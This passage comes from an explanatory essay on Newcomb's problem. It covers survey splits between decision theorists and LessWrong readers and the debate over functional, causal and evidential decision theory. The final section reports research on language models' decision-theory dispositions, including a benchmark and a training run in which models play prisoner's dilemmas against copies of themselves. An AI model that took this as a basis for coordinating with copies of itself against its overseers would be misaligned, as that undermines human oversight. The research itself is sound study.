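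Different readings of the question can't fully explain the gap, because many LessWrong readers also say that one-boxing is right when you are standing in front of the boxes, which causal decision theorists deny. Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if everyone answered the same question, because neither the PhilPapers Surveys nor the LessWrong survey asked about the act and the agent separately.

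### Minds, bodies and algorithms

Some people trace the disagreement to how you think of yourself. If you are your body, the prediction happened elsewhere, before you chose. But you could also think of yourself as the algorithm your brain runs. Then, if the Predictor ran the same algorithm, you might say you were making the choice there too.

Bensinger checked this against the survey's question on personal identity. Of the 18 decision theorists who answered, 67% accepted the psychological view, on which you continue to exist as long as your mental life does, compared with 44% of all philosophers in the comparable departments. Of the 12 decision theorists who answered a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital copy, five (42%) thought the person would survive and one thought the person would die. Among philosophers in general, 28% thought the person would survive and 54% thought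 they would die.

The specialists therefore seem closer than other philosophers to thinking of themselves as software, yet they are also the most inclined to take both boxes. Bensinger concludes that either the explanation is wrong or the specialists have not followed their view to its logical conclusion. A third possibility is that the two positions are consistent. The psychological view is about what it takes for you to survive, and you could accept it while denying that your choice today has any control over what a copy of you did yesterday. One-boxers of this kind and causal decision theorists disagree about whether you have that control. The figures are evidence against a simple link between views of personal identity and one-boxing, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 18 people.

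Some of Shulman's commenters thought that two-boxers must believe in a mysterious free will that nobody could predict. The survey doesn't support this either. Shulman notes that decision theorists are more likely than other faculty to be physicalists and to think that we can have free will even if earlier causes fix everything we do. One commenter wrote that he considered himself "quite predictable and deterministic" and took both boxes anyway.

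### Hedging between theories

Shulman suggested that LessWrong readers may be more willing than philosophers to allow for uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. Because the million is so much larger than the thousand, even a small chance that the one-boxers are right could justify taking one box.

With a Predictor that is 99% accurate, EDT favours one box by $979,000, while CDT favours two boxes by $1,000. Let p be your confidence that EDT is correct, with the rest of your confidence in CDT. If you weight each theory's stakes by how likely you think it is, you should take one box when:

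p × 979,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000

This simplifies to p > 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. Someone who is 99.8% sure that CDT is correct should still take one box.

The calculation assumes that a dollar of expected value in one theory counts the same as a dollar in the other. This has some support, since both theories assign the same value to each outcome. But an act's expected value measures different things in the two theories. In CDT it measures what the act can bring about, and in EDT it measures how good it would be to learn that you had done it. A causal decision theorist can say that your choice could never win or lose the $979,000, so that sum should not outweigh a real gain of $1,000.

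Nothing within CDT fixes the exchange rate. Multiplying all its values by 1,000 changes none of its advice, but raises the threshold for taking one box from 0.1% to about 50.5%. Someone who thinks that no exchange rate is correct might instead follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true, without hedging.

Even if the calculation is correct, it applies to philosophers too. Few of them can be more than 99.9% sure of CDT, so nearly all should take one box. Hedging explains the gap only if LessWrong readers hedge and philosophers don't, or if philosophers were reporting which theory they believe rather than what they would do.

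Shulman polled LessWrong readers on how confident they were in one-boxing to test this idea, though he called the test weak. Most respondents were at least 99% confident, which looks more like conviction than hedging. But someone who had done the calculation above could also be very confident that one-boxing is the right choice while remaining unsure about the theory behind it.

A smaller prize would better distinguish convinced evidential decision theorists from people who take one box as a hedge. One commenter asked what people would do if the closed box might hold $1,500 instead of a million. With a 99% accurate Predictor, evidential decision theory (EDT) still favours one box by $470, so those convinced of it should not change their answer. Someone who was only hedging would need to be at least 68% confident in EDT to take one box, so most hedgers should switch to two. The person who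 was asked switched to two boxes at first, then went back to one.

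## What the disagreement means for causal and functional decision theory

Survey respondents chose between one box and two, but were not asked which decision theory they held. Someone who takes one box may be following EDT or FDT, hedging between theories, or just thinking about the million. Neal recommends one box on causal grounds if the Predictor works by simulating your thoughts. Two-boxers aren't all causal decision theorists either, since some philosophers have refined EDT into versions that recommend both boxes.

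LessWrong's one-box majority therefore doesn't show that its readers supported FDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) set out the theory after the forum's 2012 survey. Many LessWrong readers probably had earlier versions of the theory in mind when they chose one box, but nobody asked them about this.

### How functional decision theory works

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are working out 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both will show 7,336 because they carry out the same addition. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to explain how a prediction can match a later choice. You choose by some decision procedure, and the Predictor has a model of it. If the procedure had a different output, your choice and the prediction would both be different. They call this relation subjunctive dependence.

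FDT's rule is to pick the output that would have the best results if your procedure gave it everywhere that somebody runs or models the procedure. In the notation used earlier for EDT, the probability of a state given your act becomes its probability on the supposition that your procedure outputs that act:

F(A) = Σ P(S if the procedure outputs A) × value(A and S)

With a 99% accurate Predictor, the closed box has a 99% chance of being full if your procedure outputs "one box" and a 1% chance if it outputs "two boxes". EDT uses the same probabilities, so FDT and EDT give each option the same value and both recommend one box.

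The two theories recommend different actions in the smoking lesion problem. A genetic lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. You value smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same amounts as before. It therefore recommends giving up a harmless pleasure just to avoid evidence that you have the lesion.

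In the smoking lesion problem, CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, because your chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking adds $1,000. Functional decision theorists distinguish this from Newcomb's problem because the Predictor, unlike the lesion, reasons about your decision procedure.

Defenders of EDT reply that you would notice your craving before you chose, so the choice itself would give you no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the problem is contrived and suggest that philosophers drop it. They prefer a blackmail case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to you only if either you have no termites and will pay her $1,000 on getting the letter, or you have termites and won't pay.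 Once the letter arrives, paying would be strong evidence that you have no termites, so EDT recommends it. But paying doesn't affect whether you have termites, and CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

### Whether the richer agent is the more rational one

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued for taking one box because rational agents should win, so something must be wrong with a theory whose followers predictably end up poorer. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

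Causal decision theorists usually argue that the Predictor rewards irrationality, and that anyone can design a game that rewards a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such games are possible, but say that this argument begs the question because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational.

Judging theories by how much their followers win also counts against EDT. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see both boxes full. If you do see both full, CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and you already know what the boxes contain. An accurate Predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories nearly always find the second box empty.

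FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even with the million in plain sight. Assume 99% accuracy, and that anyone who sees an empty box takes the $1,000. The two policies are then worth:

Leave the $1,000 when both are full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

Take both when both are full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) concludes from such cases that the money evidential decision theorists win doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't carry over to similar problems.

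The argument from winnings needs some account of which problems are fair tests. In the comments on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, Yudkowsky proposed that only your decision should affect the payoff, and he described a separate class of fair problems for each theory. CDT does best where payoffs depend only on your physical act. Timeless decision theory, his forerunner of FDT, does best where they depend on the kind of decision you make in the situation you actually meet. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes falls outside that second class, since someone who finds the box empty loses money because of what she would have done had it been full.

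Defining fairness in terms of choices alone also counts some odd problems as fair. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. The payoff depends only on what you do, yet the FDT agent always loses. They consider this game unfair but have no general rule that excludes it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), objects that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the winnings depend on the contents of a box that you can't control. He sees no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always does best.

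Another fair comparison is between people who had the same opportunities. Causal decision theorists, who take both boxes, always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers who faced an identical closed box. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replies that your opportunities should depend on what you think you might get while you are still deciding. By that standard everyone has the same opportunities, and one-boxers come out richer again. Spencer finds this unconvincing because a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 is plainly a better opportunity than a choice between nothing and $1,000.

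Spencer also describes a game in which the argument from winnings seems stronger against causal decision theory (CDT) than it does in Newcomb's problem. You may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever box it expects you not to take. If it expects you to take the envelope, a coin toss decides which box gets the money. If you can't tell which box you will end up choosing, CDT values each box at $50 and recommends either one over the envelope. But people who take a box nearly always get nothing. Unequal opportunities don't explain this, because there is always $100 in one of the boxes and $40 in the envelope.

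Sjölander complains that people on both sides say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes measuring the average result if everyone in a population followed a given theory, perhaps because they had learned it at school. In Newcomb's problem, that result would depend largely on when they learned it. Nearly all of them would get the million if they learned to take one box before the Predictor examined them, but learning it afterwards would cost each of them $1,000.

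### Judging acts or judging decision procedures

Greene compares a decision theorist to a scientist running an experiment. If you vary the act and hold the contents of the box fixed, taking both boxes always produces $1,000 more. If you instead vary the decision theory that people follow and let the predictions change with it, theories that recommend one-boxing produce far more. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks the disagreement is over what to test.

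Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, thinks FDT gives "insane recommendations" about what to do. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people rarely target those who would refuse. Schwarz answers that you have already been blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer one of your options.

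Schwarz agrees that an engineer might want to build an agent that refuses to pay, but he says the engineer could do this by giving a causal decision theorist enough pride to prefer ruin to paying. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz says practically never comes up in a world like ours. LessWrong readers who expect AIs to run copies of one another have less reason to agree that the problem is so rare.

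Schwarz also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make your life worse. Having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. A commenter on his blog objected that the story can't work if every generation reasoned this way, because the first generation would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he never assumed perfect correlation between the generations, so the case involves no contradiction.

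The best-known objection to functional decision theory (FDT) is in the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines that you must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only because she expected you to take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will learn from your example. MacAskill says FDT recommends the left box, even though you know you will burn. He thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the option with the better outcome when you are certain what each option leads to.

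Abram Demski, a researcher who defends this family of theories, replied in the comments that you should judge the choice by the odds before the prediction. Someone who would take the left box even with a bomb in it almost never finds one there and saves $100. If you value your life at L dollars, that policy is better when:

L × 1/10^24 < 100

That holds for any L below 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares the person looking at the bomb to a gambler who has lost an excellent bet and now calls it irrational.

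His comparison explains why you might want to be someone who takes the left box, but not why you should still take it once you have seen the bomb, since you still have a decision to make and a gambler who has lost doesn't. Wei Dai, another contributor to these theories, pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, you can take the left box when it is safe and the right box when it isn't, and the problem disappears. If it did see a bomb, you might be the simulation yourself. Dai accepts that a person who cares only about herself would still take the right box, and thinks the theory suits AIs better because they don't need to be built with that kind of selfishness.

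MacAskill would apply CDT separately to everything, including acts, rules and characters. On this view, it can be right to become the kind of person who cooperates or refuses blackmail, even though some of the resulting acts are irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares find this unsatisfactory because they expect a correct theory to recommend its own continued use. CDT doesn't do so when you can rewrite your own mind before the prediction. MacAskill replies that the best procedure for a real agent would be a set of rough rules of thumb, unlike any of the three theories.

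He also doubts that FDT recommends one box as often as its supporters assume. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the Predictor only asks where you come from. It isn't modelling your decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend both boxes. Demski accepts that two-boxing may be right when the prediction is this crude. The Predictors that Neal thinks somebody could build today rely on statistical patterns of this sort, so in a real experiment FDT and CDT might well agree. The PhilPapers question didn't specify how the Predictor works, so a careful functional decision theorist could have answered it either way.

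FDT also has an unsolved technical problem. To apply its rule, you have to suppose that your procedure gives an output it does not give, which is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 equals something other than 7,336. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so the supposition would imply that the closed box is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out what depends on a procedure perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Demski also considers it a grave difficulty, but thinks CDT will turn out to have it too. In his view physics is ultimately mathematics, so supposing that you acted differently means supposing that some mathematical fact was different.

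FDT has had some academic success since then. Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), arguing that it handles the counterexamples to both older theories. The second PhilPapers Survey, a few months later, had no question about FDT.

### How far to defer to specialists

Specialists know the arguments for both answers better than almost anyone, which is a reason to take their preference for two boxes seriously, as Shulman did. Most people would defer to a similar majority of engineers about whether a bridge is safe. The usual reply is that most specialists may favor two boxes because of who enters the field or how it trains them.

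A headcount is also a poor guide when people learn from each other. About 34 of the specialists who took a side in 2020 chose two boxes and 10 chose one. If each had a 55% chance of being right and answered independently, their majority of 24 would multiply the odds in favour of two boxes by (0.55/0.45)^24, or about 120. By the same calculation, LessWrong's 726 one-boxers and 78 two-boxers would multiply the odds in favour of one box by more than 10^56. Neither figure means much, because LessWrong readers have read many of the same posts and specialists have read many of the same papers.

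Decision theorists have no track record on Newcomb's problem comparable to engineers' record of bridges that stayed up, because they disagree about whether leaving with more money counts as success. Still, most of them favor taking both boxes, which is a good reason not to dismiss the case for it as a simple mistake. Bourget and Chalmers, who ran the surveys, do not offer their results as a guide to which views are true.

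LessWrong readers could defer completely to the specialists and still keep much of their position. The specialists were asked which boxes to take, and a reader could accept their answer while thinking that an AI should be built to take one box. MacAskill's version of CDT allows this combination.

### The same split in AI models

Researchers now put these questions to language models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, publishes results from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions created at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Caspar Oesterheld, who also helped collect the polls on Newcomb's problem, wrote most of the questions. 407 have correct answers and test how well a model reasons about such problems. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and aren't scored because they have no objectively correct answer.

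Some of the questions involve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One attitude question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models, is about what to do when the other player is an exact copy of you. CDT recommends defecting, since your choice has no effect on the copy's. EDT and FDT recommend cooperating.

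In another experiment, researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on games like this against copies of itself. Two cooperators got one point each, and two defectors got nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got two points and the cooperator lost one. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the rest, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If half the answers were "cooperate", a cooperator would average about −0.07 points and a defector about 1.07. Training therefore favoured defection, although a group of cooperators would score higher than a group of defectors.

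The change went beyond the games. When asked directly, Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two switched the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setup to make the effect easy to find, and they don't know how large it would be when training commercial models. For comparison, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which theory they preferred, and both chose FDT every time.

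One DTBench question mentions that LessWrong users typically favour taking one box. After an early training run, Kimi answered in favour of CDT and called the forum's members "wannabe rationalists". But training doesn't seem to have made the model more hostile to LessWrong in general. The untrained model made similar remarks in about half of its CDT answers to that question. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong users are systematically overconfident, the model answered yes 80 times out of 100 before the final training run and 58 times out of 100 afterwards.
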